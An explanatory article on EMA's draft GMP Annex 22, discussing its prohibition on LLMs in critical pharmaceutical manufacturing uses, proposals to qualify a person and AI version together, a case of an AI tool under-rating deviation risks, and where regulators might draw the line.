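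Drapeau thinks the prohibition may not last, but these problems would remain if EMA removed it. A prohibition means inspectors don't have to judge how well each factory has dealt with the problems. An inspector who finds an LLM making batch-release decisions can object without examining its test results.

### The case for grading each use

GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters on Annex 22 opposed banning particular technologies. They preferred to base the requirements on the intended use and how critical it is.

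Drapeau proposes that a factory test the person and the AI together. He compares this with an aseptic process simulation, in which workers fill sterile vials with a nutrient liquid instead of the medicine. If microbes grow in the vials, the run fails, whether the fault lay with the room, the equipment or the workers. Similarly, a factory would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an AI system for one task, and would reassess the qualification if the person, the version or the task changed.

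The factory would give reviewers specific tests, such as spotting an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This resembles planting faults to measure the share that reviewers catch, and it is more demanding than a general course on AI. Drapeau acknowledges that reviewers would still have to catch errors they may be unable to see. His article doesn't report a trial of the method.

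Bhandari describes a case that shows the main weakness of leaving the grading to firms. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from approved procedures. Staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. But a periodic review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one packaging site as medium or low, including some that should have been high.

The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it lowered its rating when words such as "sterile" were missing. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of ratings. The firm now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how a firm can misjudge its own risks even when a person approves every decision.

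### Where to draw the line

The draft's prohibition also depends on the firm's judgement of which applications are critical. Bhandari's client could argue that its tool had no direct impact on patients because it only made suggestions. An inspector could reply that a low rating may cut short an investigation and allow a bad batch to reach patients. The draft's wording seems to allow both readings.

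The draft excludes LLMs because identical inputs might not give identical outputs, but Suzuki's self-hosted LLM avoided that problem. It appears to meet the draft's conditions on static and deterministic models, yet the draft still excludes LLMs by name. Determinism is also a poor way to decide which models are safe, since repeatable answers can still be wrong.

A regulator could instead prohibit AI from making certain decisions, whatever the type of model. EMA asked experts at its workshop whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. It also asked whether the safeguards might sometimes take so much effort that generative AI would be impractical.

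A rule such as "no AI may release a batch of medicine without an independent laboratory test" would not become outdated when new kinds of model appeared. An inspector could enforce it by asking for the laboratory results. The regulator would still have to choose which decisions such rules cover, but firms could no longer exempt a decision by rating their own risks as low.
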